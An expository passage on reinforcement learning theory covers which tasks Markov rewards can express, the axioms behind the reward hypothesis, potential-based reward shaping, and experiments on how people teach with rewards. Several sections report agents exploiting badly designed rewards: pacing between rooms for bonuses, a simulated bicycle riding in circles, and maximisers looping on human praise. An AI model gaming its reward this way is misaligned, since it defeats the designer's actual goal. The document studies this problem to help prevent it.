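The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's description of the task. But a description that orders all policies can be very long, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The polynomial running time also depends on allowing any numbers as rewards. If rewards must come from a fixed, finite set, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists for an ordering of policies is NP-hard.

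When no single reward function can express a task, several together may. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the corridor task two rewards and a minimum value for each. One reward is 1 for each use of the west corridor, with a minimum of 2, and the other is −1 for each use, with a minimum of −8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of uses is 0 for EE, 4.7 for EW, 5.3 for WE and 10 for WW, so only the acceptable policies meet both minimums. Miura proves that enough rewards of this kind can separate any finite sets of good and bad deterministic policies, unless a good policy and a bad one have identical weights ρ. Other policies that Alice would reject may still meet the minimums. For example, a robot that tosses a coin at every door averages 5 discounted uses of the west corridor, which meets both minimums, but half the time it comes back the way it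 went.

### How often random tasks have a reward function

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on them. Each data point was the share of 200 random sets for which a reward function existed. The environment usually had four states, three actions with randomly chosen but fixed effects, and a discount factor γ of 0.95. Each set usually contained two policies. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the actions' effects, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

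In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no reward function. More sets had one under the looser requirement than under the strict one. The share of sets with a reward function fell as the number of good policies grew and, most noticeably, as those policies became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they used, but they take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases.

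The results are weaker evidence about tasks people would actually set. No reward function can make two policies the only acceptable ones if they differ in more than one state, and most randomly drawn pairs do. With four states and three actions, only 324 of the 3,240 pairs of policies differ in a single state. A designer's acceptable policies usually have something in common, such as avoiding the lab, and permit any action where the choice makes no difference. Such sets are much more likely to fit the list-by-list pattern that Skalse and Abate describe.

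In another experiment, Abel and colleagues trained agents on the textbook grid with the fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. They compared the usual reward, which is 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, with one that their algorithm had designed for two very cautious policies. When next to the fire, these policies never move towards the goal. They move at right angles and wait for a slip to carry them forward. Over 50 runs, agents with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. Agents with the usual reward learned more slowly, and they settled on policies that did not quite match because that reward makes slightly different behaviour optimal. The comparison favours the designed reward, which the algorithm could construct only because the experimenters had already specified the right behaviour in every state.

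### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she has a finite list of possible environments with the same states and actions, the algorithm can combine their inequalities and look for one reward function that satisfies them all. Sometimes no such function exists, even though each environment has a suitable reward function of its own.

The proof uses two environments, each with a start state and two other states, left and right. The agent moves from the start to either one with equal probability. Alice accepts policies that take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other side, so an acceptable policy takes the agent to the left state and keeps it there. In the second environment, the effects are reversed, so the same policy takes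 the agent to the right state and keeps it there. If the reward depends only on the state, Alice has to make the left state more rewarding in the first environment and the right state more rewarding in the second.

This example holds only if rewards cannot depend on actions. If Alice can give 0 for the correct action in each state and −1 for the wrong one, the same reward function works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts arise when rewards depend on actions, but their proof does not cover that case.

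Skalse and Abate prove a related result about tasks that depend on what the agent could do, as well as on what it does. One such task is "You should always be able to return to the start", which would rule out the parcel robot going through a door that locks behind it. In any particular building, Alice can penalise entering rooms with no way back, but she has to work out which rooms these are, and the penalties may be wrong for the next building. Their result is that no ordinary reward function ranks policies correctly in every environment, except for tasks that do not really depend on what is possible. They consider rewards made for one environment a poor substitute, because people use reinforcement learning largely to set tasks in environments they do not yet know.

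### What the lab penalty has to be

Ordinary delivery also shows how much a reward function depends on the environment. With the same reward of 1 for the office, a lab penalty of c and γ = 0.9, the lab route is worth 0.9 − c and the hall route 0.81, so the robot takes the hall route only if c is greater than 0.09. If the designer marks the lab as bad with a smaller penalty, the robot still goes through it, because arriving one move earlier adds 0.09, which is more than the penalty subtracts.

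If the discount factor is γ and the detour around the lab takes n moves, the detour's value is γⁿ⁻¹ and the penalty has to exceed γ − γⁿ⁻¹.

| Discount factor | Detour of 3 moves | Detour of 10 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With a penalty of 0.05, the robot goes through the lab when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but around by the hall when γ is 0.99, so the reward function has no definite meaning until γ is fixed. Abel and colleagues treat γ as part of the environment, so Alice cannot choose it. A penalty of 0.5 is more than enough to keep the robot out of the lab in the original building, but slightly too small in one where the detour takes ten moves.

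The penalty also determines what the robot does when somebody blocks the detour. With γ = 0.9, it uses the lab if the penalty is below 0.9 and waits if the penalty is above 0.9, as the earlier penalties of 0.5 and 1 showed. If Alice would rather have the parcel arrive through the lab than not at all, the penalty has to be below 0.9 but still above the threshold for taking the detour when it is open. Some penalty meets both conditions in any given building, for example anything between 0.51 and 0.9 when the detour takes ten moves. But the threshold rises towards 0.9 as the detour gets longer, so no single penalty works in every building.

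## The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The corridor task would refute Sutton's hypothesis that reward can express every goal only if coming back by the other corridor counts as a goal in the hypothesis's sense. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and three colleagues gave each phrase of the hypothesis a precise meaning and proved which conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward function to express it.

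### Goals as preferences over histories

A *history* is a finite sequence of steps, each made up of an observation and an action. When chance is involved, a policy produces a probability distribution over histories, called a *lottery*. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means they are equally good. The environment is not part of this definition, so a designer can prefer delivery through the hall to delivery through the lab before seeing the floor plan. The floor plan only limits which lotteries the robot can bring about.

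To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues cut their histories off after n steps. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, from some n onwards, its n-step lottery is at least as good as that of π₂. A policy that has a robot spend its first hour charging can therefore still be preferred if it later moves ahead and stays there. Some policies remain unranked. Suppose that one policy earns 1 and then alternates between −2 and 2, without discounting, while another earns nothing. The first policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1, so neither policy stays ahead. Abel and Ho consider this definition of policy preference natural, but only one of several possible.

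Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step. A factor of 1 everywhere gives the undiscounted sum of rewards, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounting, and a factor of 0 on entering the office excludes any reward after delivery. The hypothesis is then that every goal has a reward function and a discount function that together rank policies as the goal does.

### Four axioms and a utility function

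In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms for preferences over lotteries. Suppose the designer ranks delivery through the hall (H) above waiting at the dock (W), and waiting above delivery through the lab (L).

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If the hall route would wake a sleeping patient, the designer still has to compare it with waiting. She may be indifferent, but she cannot have no view.
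- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Since H is better than W and W is better than L, H has to be better than L.
- **Independence:** A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's battery is flat one morning in ten, so that it waits whatever its instructions. Instructions to use the hall and instructions to use the lab make a difference only on the other mornings, so the designer must still prefer the hall.
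- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the hall and the lab has to be exactly as good as waiting.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility.

The break-even probability p in the continuity axiom gives the sizes of utilities their meaning. With γ = 0.9 and a lab penalty of 1, the hall route (H), waiting (W) and the lab route (L) were worth 0.81, 0 and −0.10. Waiting is then as good as a gamble with an 11% chance of the hall route and an 89% chance of the lab route. With a penalty of 5, the lab route is worth −4.1, and the gamble needs an 84% chance of the hall route to be as good as waiting. The three outcomes have the same ranking under both penalties, but a designer who chooses the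 larger one tolerates much less risk of the lab route.

The designer can give H and L any two numbers, as long as H gets the larger one. The break-even probabilities then fix all the other utilities. If H is 1 and L is 0, for example, W must be 0.11. Two utility functions therefore represent the same preferences exactly when one is a times the other plus b, with a > 0, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A single utility has no meaning on its own, but ratios of differences between utilities do. W lies 11% of the way from L to H on every scale, and this ratio determines which gambles the designer would accept.

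### The fifth axiom and the recursion

The first four axioms already guarantee a reward function if rewards may depend on the whole past. The reward for a step is then simply the utility that it adds to the history so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. Under the axiom, putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. In utilities, this is

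u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

An axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t), which turns the weights into probabilities:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

If γ(t) = 1, both sides are even gambles, one between "t, then A" and B, and the other between "t, then B" and A. The designer has to be indifferent between the two gambles, so she cannot care whether t delays A or B.

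Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the single step t. For any history h, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For the hall route, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on reaching the office, this gives 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.81. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some r and γ produce their utilities through this recursion.

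The recursion also follows from the uniqueness of utilities. Suppose that adding t at the start never changes which of two continuations the designer prefers. Then u(t·h) and u(h), as functions of h, represent the same preferences, so u(t·h) must equal u(h) multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier is the discount factor and the constant is the reward. Apart from steps after which nothing matters, the fifth axiom therefore amounts to requiring that the past not affect preferences about the future and that discount factors not exceed 1.

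Here the discount factor comes from the goal, whereas in the 2021 work on Alice and Bob it was part of the environment. Rewards are also less flexible than utilities. Because the empty history has utility 0, the designer can multiply all rewards by a positive number but cannot add a constant to them. Adding 1 to each of the parcel robot's rewards would add 2.71 to the value of the hall route, which ends after three moves, and 10 to the value of waiting forever, so a robot that maximises value would never leave the dock.

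Bowling and colleagues also give a quick algorithm that recovers r and γ from preferences. It uses break-even probabilities to find the utility of each step t taken once, which is r(t), and taken twice, which by the recursion is (1 + γ(t))r(t). These two utilities determine γ(t) unless r(t) is 0. Most of the parcel robot's steps have a reward of 0, so finding their discount factors would take comparisons with other histories.

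### What goes wrong in the two counterexamples

The two kinds of counterexample from 2021 fail for different reasons. In one, Alice accepts a robot that would turn back if it were in the lab and rejects one that would not, although neither ever enters the lab. The two robots' policies produce the same lottery over histories, so a goal defined over histories has to treat them as equal. Alice's preference therefore violates the assumption that links policies to histories, not any of the five axioms.

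The corridor task violates the fifth axiom. The robot should return by the corridor it did not take on the way out, so "west" must be the better continuation after going out east, and "east" after going out west. But under the fifth axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues explain the failure using only one of the outward corridors, but the contradiction needs both, since a preference for returning west would not violate the axiom if it held whichever way the robot went out.

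Miura instead suggests that such sets of policies violate independence. The two diagnoses are compatible because they define outcomes differently. If an outcome is only a count of how often the robot uses each corridor in each direction, a coin toss between the two acceptable policies gives the same expected counts as a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones. This violates independence, which requires a mix of better policies to be better than a mix of worse ones. If outcomes are whole histories, the mixes differ, so independence can hold, and the fifth axiom fails instead.

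### Gaps, cycles and strict priorities

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness. It cites Ruth Chang's point that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Incomparability is different from indifference. If the designer is indifferent between a fast, noisy route and a slow, quiet one, she should prefer the fast route once it becomes a second faster, but if she finds the two incomparable, she may still have no preference.

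Without completeness, she can leave such pairs unranked. She might score speed and quiet separately, and prefer one policy to another only if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. The robot still has to take some route, but the goal no longer determines which.

Transitivity looks harder to give up, since someone with cyclical preferences might pay for each swap around the cycle and end up with what they started with. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal can be cyclical. But *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) points to ordinary rules that produce cycles. Suppose a designer scores a robot's position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. With scores of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), the second option beats the first, the third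 beats the second, and the first beats the third. Majority votes can also produce cycles, even if each voter's preferences are transitive.

Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the reward with a number for each pair of steps that represents how strongly the user prefers one to the other. A policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy in the long-run average of these comparisons. They prove that such a policy exists under a standard condition on the environment, that it need not depend on the past, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. It may have to choose at random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where the only optimal policy plays each option with probability one third.

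Dropping the continuity axiom allows strict priorities. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that utilities then become lists of numbers ordered lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the first number that differs decides between two lotteries. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study the case of a single disastrous outcome. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a lottery with any chance of disaster is worse than every lottery without one. Two numbers are then enough. The first depends only on the probability of disaster, and the second, which ranks the safe outcomes, matters only when those probabilities are equal.

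Suppose entering the lab is the disaster. No gamble between the hall and the lab is then exactly as good as waiting, because any chance of entering the lab makes the gamble worse. If the hall route carries a one-in-a-million risk of ending up in the lab, the robot waits at the dock forever. A lab penalty of two million would have the same effect, but with that penalty the robot would set off if the risk were one in a billion. A large enough penalty can therefore reproduce the best policy in a known building, but no finite penalty expresses the priority in every building.

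Lexicographic goals keep much of the convenience of rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, some deterministic policy that needs no memory is optimal from every starting state. They also concede that goals which rule out every trade-off may be uncommon in practice. If every available action carries a slightly different risk, the robot chooses by risk alone and ignores delivery.

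### Constraints on an average

Engineers often want to maximize reward while keeping another expected score above a limit. In a simple example, each outcome has a reward and a constraint score, and the expected constraint score must not be negative. Any lottery that meets the constraint is better than any that does not.

| Lottery | Expected reward | Expected score | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
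| A | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Even mix of A and C | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Even mix of B and C | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |

A is better than B, because B breaks the constraint. But when each is mixed with C, both mixtures meet the constraint and the one containing B earns more, which violates independence. The preferences also violate continuity. C is worse than A and better than B, so continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as C. If A has a probability of at least one half, the gamble meets the constraint and earns at least 2, which beats C. If the probability is lower, the gamble breaks the constraint and loses to C.

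The best lottery chooses B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. It earns 6.67 on average, and its expected score is 0. If B stands for a trip through the lab, the robot offsets its visits there with trips on which it stays well away. The constraint formally allows this, but a designer who wanted to keep the robot out probably did not intend it. She would have to apply the limit to each trip separately, as a trajectory constraint in planning does.

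Constraints on averages can also make a robot abandon its plan. Suppose a coin toss gives it C on tails and a choice between A and B on heads. Before the toss, planning to choose B is better, because the expected reward is 5 instead of 1. If the coin lands heads and the robot applies the constraint again, B is unacceptable and it switches to A. Bowling and colleagues find it much easier to imagine rejecting independence than accepting such a switch, in which a preference changes merely because a possible history has become the actual one. However, a robot can avoid the switch by keeping to its original plan. That makes sense if the constraint applies to an average over many robots, some of whose coins will have landed tails.

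A common training method also conflicts with independence. Many learning programs choose actions at random, favoring better ones, and add a bonus to a state's value for how evenly the agent spreads its choices. A state where the agent chooses between two actions is then worth more than the average value of those actions, though independence requires the two values to be equal. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restricts independence to chance events in the environment and treats the bonus as the value of being able to choose. With further axioms about choice, he derives the standard formula for the action probabilities and the exact size of the bonus. Pitis acknowledges that one of these axioms is strong and unsuitable when actions are near-duplicates. If the designer gave the hall door a second label and counted it as another action, the dock would gain value even though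 the robot could do nothing new.

### Risk

Some designers care about uncertainty itself. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that both values of the first reward are equally likely, and that the goal is to maximize the average total reward minus a penalty for each unit of its variance. If the penalty is above 2 per unit, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Because this choice depends on the first reward, Bowling and colleagues conclude that the fifth axiom fails and recommend adding that reward to the state.

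Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan instead attribute the trouble with risk to the independence axiom, citing the economist Maurice Allais. In his best-known example, many people prefer a guaranteed million to an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. When an 89% chance of a million is replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the second option, which violates independence.

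The variance penalty breaks both axioms. Under it, a guaranteed total of 2 is better than a guaranteed total of 1, but an even chance of 2 or 1 is worse than a guaranteed 1. Adding the first reward to the state therefore recovers the best policy in this example but not the preference behind it. The preference is also strange, because an agent that has already received 1 turns down another 1 even though accepting would give it a higher total than usual.

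A designer can express caution without this oddity by using a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total reward grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5, changing the rewards cannot produce such a utility, because any two reward functions that rank all conceivable trajectories alike have discounted sums that differ only in scale and shift.

The variable discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem permits some exceptions. Suppose delivering n parcels is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so one parcel is worth 0.5, two 0.75 and three 0.875. A reward of 0.5 for each delivery produces these utilities if the discount factor is 0.5 for deliveries and 1 for all other steps. The robot would then prefer two certain deliveries, worth 0.75, to an even chance of ten or none, worth just under 0.5. For most other utility curves, whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on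 how much the agent has already collected, so the state has to include a running total. Abel and Ho mention recent work that uses such a total for goals like keeping the overall return within a given range.

### Several rewards, and tasks about what is possible

Strict priorities and constraints are two of many rules for combining several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule's ranking of all policies only if some fixed weighted sum of the rewards also does. This excludes almost every rule that isn't a weighted sum. One of the excluded rules they discuss ranks policies by the reward they do worst on. If an agent can collect one of two rewards at each step, its best choice may depend on which it has collected less of, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

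Miura keeps the rewards separate and gives each a minimum, so two rewards can express the corridor task. This method can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies unless some unacceptable policy visits states and takes actions exactly as often, on average, as a random mix of acceptable ones. When the method works, it needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, because each reward can exclude one of them. A single reward with a minimum is enough only if no mix of acceptable policies matches a mix of unacceptable ones in this way, and the corridor task fails that condition. Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this extra expressivity always means breaking an axiom.

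Modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the start, do not fit the framework even if we drop all five axioms. Suppose the robot walks from the dock to the hall in two buildings, and the door locks behind it in only one. If it never tries to go back, its histories may be identical, yet it has failed the task only in the building where the door locks. A preference over histories cannot distinguish the two cases unless the observations reveal which doors lock. Skalse and Abate express modal tasks with a reward that depends on the rules of the environment as well as on the state and action. They argue that such tasks are useful because they may make behaviour more robust. For example, a robot trained in a simulation that understates some danger is safer if it also avoids states from which it could quickly get into trouble.

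### Do the axioms define goals or exclude some of them?

We can read the theorem as a definition of "goal". Bowling and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that constrained problems do not always respect their notion of goals and purposes. They also set aside the evidence that people violate the axioms, arguing that how someone behaves is distinct from how they would express a goal. But if only preferences that satisfy the axioms count as goals, the reward hypothesis is true by definition. It then cannot help a designer determine whether the task she has in mind is a goal in this sense.

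Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan read the same theorem as a list of restrictions. On their reading, anyone who writes a Markov reward forces their goal to satisfy five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. David Abel co-wrote both papers, so the two readings do not come from opposing camps.

The case for including an axiom in the definition of a goal is strongest for independence, because agents that violate it may abandon their own plans or turn down a free reward. The case is weaker for transitivity, since a group can have cyclical preferences without any of its members being confused. Strict priorities are consistent and still lead to well-behaved optimal policies, so it would be arbitrary to deny that "deliver the parcel, but above all stay out of the lab" is a goal. It would be just as arbitrary to exclude preferences that leave some options unranked, although an agent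 needs a further rule to choose between those options.

The fifth axiom is the hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality. Wanting to come back by the other corridor is ordinary, but whether that preference satisfies the axiom depends on whether the designer recorded the last corridor used in each observation.

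## Reward shaping, and rewards given by human teachers

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank, but designers usually want to make less uniform changes. A robot rewarded only for entering the office learns nothing until it happens to get there, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping. The extra rewards should speed up learning without changing the goal, and whether they do depends on their form.

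### Paying for progress

Suppose the parcel robot is in the hall, γ is 0.9, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every move from the hall to the stairs. Delivering the parcel is now worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. But the robot can step back into the hall and collect the bonus again. If it paces between the two rooms forever, it earns 0.3 on every second move, which is worth

0.3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58.

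The best policy therefore never delivers the parcel. A bonus below about 0.21 would do no harm here. If γ were 0.99, the limit would be about 0.02, because later bonuses would count almost as much as the first.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training a program to ride a simulated bicycle. As Klassen recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and aims each day to beat the previous day's time. If she isn't penalized for getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and improve again repeatedly.

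### A bonus that the robot pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms come to

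(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Here γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state does not depend on the policy, and that γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes over an endless trajectory if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

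To give the robot a reward of 0.3 for reaching the stairs, the designer can set Φ(stairs) to 1/3 and every other potential to 0. Entering the stairs from the hall then adds 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and leaving them subtracts 1/3. A round trip from the hall adds 0.3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and delivery is still worth 0.3 + 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.9, as it was before shaping.

| Policy, starting in the hall | No shaping | Bonus of 0.3 | Potential of 1/3 |
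|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Pace once, then deliver | 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Pace forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loop can earn shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, although people sometimes explain the theorem by claiming that it can't. Suppose Φ(stairs) is −1/3 instead. A robot that starts on the stairs gains 1/3 by leaving them and loses 0.3 when it returns, so a round trip earns 1/3 − 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06. Pacing forever adds 1/3 in total, but so does going straight to the office, so the robot gains nothing by choosing the loop over delivery.

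*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must be zero in every state where a trip can end, since otherwise part of it stays in the robot's total reward. Time limits can break this rule by accident. If Φ(stairs) is 2 and every trip stops after three moves, a robot that paces from the hall finishes on the stairs and keeps 0.729 × 2 = 1.46, more than the 0.9 it would get for delivering.

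### Choosing a potential

The best potential for a state is the value of the best policy from there. With a lab penalty of 1, these values are 0.81 for the dock, 0.9 for the hall, 1 for the stairs and the lab, and 0 for the office. Every move along the hall route then has a shaped reward of 0, while waiting at the dock has −0.08, turning back from the stairs −0.19 and entering the lab −0.91, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would take the right route. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, so in practice designers estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus roughly the number of moves left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent must collect four flags in order, and the potential rises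 with each flag.

Many learning programs store an estimated value for each action in each state and correct it with experience. A potential can supply the initial estimates instead of changing the reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose initial estimates are the potentials makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. So a potential is better understood as an initial guess about the world than as part of the robot's goal.

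Designers often want to recommend actions rather than states, which requires potentials of the form Φ(s, a). These lower the learned value of each action by that action's potential, so they can change which action looks best. For example, going to the stairs from the hall is worth 0.9, and waiting one move before doing so is worth 0.81. If the designer recommends going to the stairs with a potential of 0.5, the learned value of that action drops to 0.4, and the robot waits unless it adds the potential back before choosing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any extra reward into such a potential in 2015. It adds that in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method can alter the best policy, and proposed fading the extra reward out by the end of training.

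Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, potential-based bonuses are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer assumes nothing about the environment. Other bonuses can still preserve it in particular environments. For example, a plain bonus of 0.1 for reaching the stairs leaves delivery as the best policy in the five-room building. But if the office were nine moves beyond the stairs instead of one, pacing would be worth more than delivery from the hall (0.53 versus 0.49).

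### When two reward functions mean the same thing

Abel and Ho describe potential-based shaping as a change of syntax that preserves meaning, where meaning is the best behaviour. Shaping also preserves the ordering of all policies, because it changes every policy's value from a given state by the same amount. This is stronger than preserving the best policy, since the lab penalties of 0.5 and 1 gave the same best policy but different orderings.

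*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to the rewards that preserve the best policies in a given environment. The designer can give each state any new value, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less. She can also choose how much less, which lets her change much of the order among inferior policies.

Far fewer changes preserve the whole ordering of policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses three: multiplying by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose the door to the stairs sticks one time in five. The designer can take 0.4 off the reward for getting through and add 1.6 to the reward for being left in the hall, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6. If somebody mends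 the door, the averages no longer match, and the two reward functions may order policies differently.

When a task never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the same potential in every state. The parcel robot's trips do end, which is why adding 1 to its rewards made it stay at the dock. Adding 1 per step corresponds to a potential of −10 in every state, including the office, where the trip ends and the potential must be zero. If the robot kept receiving 1 per step after delivery, the hall route would gain 2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 10, the same as waiting, and the ordering would not change.

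Two reward functions are seldom exactly equivalent in practice, so researchers want to measure how far apart they are. Comparing their values directly is misleading, since the shaped and unshaped delivery rewards differ on many moves but rank all policies the same way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC, which converts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping, then measures how well the results correlate, which ignores differences in scale. EPIC also ignores what actions do in the particular environment, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two reward functions that rank all policies the same way there. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment's dynamics to define distances that are zero exactly when the policy rankings match. It proves that these distances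 give both upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by following one reward function when the other is correct.

### Praise that the learner has to interpret

So far the learner has been a program that maximises the reward it receives. A teacher who praises a child or a dog may instead expect the learner to take praise to mean "that was right". Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

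They model the second kind of learner with Bayes' rule. The learner gives more probability to the policies, among those the teacher might want, that would explain the feedback. Suppose the parcel robot thinks it equally likely that going from the hall to the stairs is right or wrong, and expects praise after 90% of right moves and 20% of wrong ones. One word of praise raises the probability that the move is right to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.95. Further praise only makes the robot more certain. A maximiser, however, treats each word of praise as additional reward, so a teacher who praises every correct move can create the same kind of loop as the bonus on the stairs.

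In the experiments, a cartoon dog had to walk from one corner of a nine-tile grid to a house in the opposite corner, following a path and avoiding four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would like certain mixtures of reward and punishment. By their own judgments of what a dog would like, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile. One six-move loop, which went up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of 1.20.

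A loop that gives net positive reward is not necessarily a problem, because finishing the task might give more, as in the example of the negative potential. Ho and colleagues therefore also calculated what a reward maximiser would do with each person's feedback. With γ = 0.99, in 38 of 39 cases it would return to a tile it had already visited.

People used feedback in different ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Most of this second group seem to have understood the task, since only five failed to mention reaching the house when asked to describe it. The wording of the scale made little difference. In a repeat of the experiment, 36 of 40 people created loops when the options were physical, such as shocks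 and biscuits, and 35 of 40 when they were verbal.

A sensible trainer might reward every step at first and stop once the dog has learned. To test whether people do this, Ho and colleagues had them train a single dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. After two perfect days, the six-move loop still yielded a reward of 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days in a longer version, it yielded 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, though people still rewarded correct steps along the way. This is the weakest part of the case that people use rewards to communicate, because the loop's reward was falling, as a reward-maximising learner would need it to.

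The final experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Each of three versions had 180 participants, divided among six programs, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as a signal. People trained the latter two well. They usually got the maximisers to stay on the path, but had much less success in getting them into the house. The task was not too hard, since simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished wrong turns could train all six programs. People did not cut their rewards for intermediate steps when the dog exploited those rewards. In one version, they gave slightly more to the maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the rewards. Replacing the dog with a child called Alex, who had to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet, gave much the same results.

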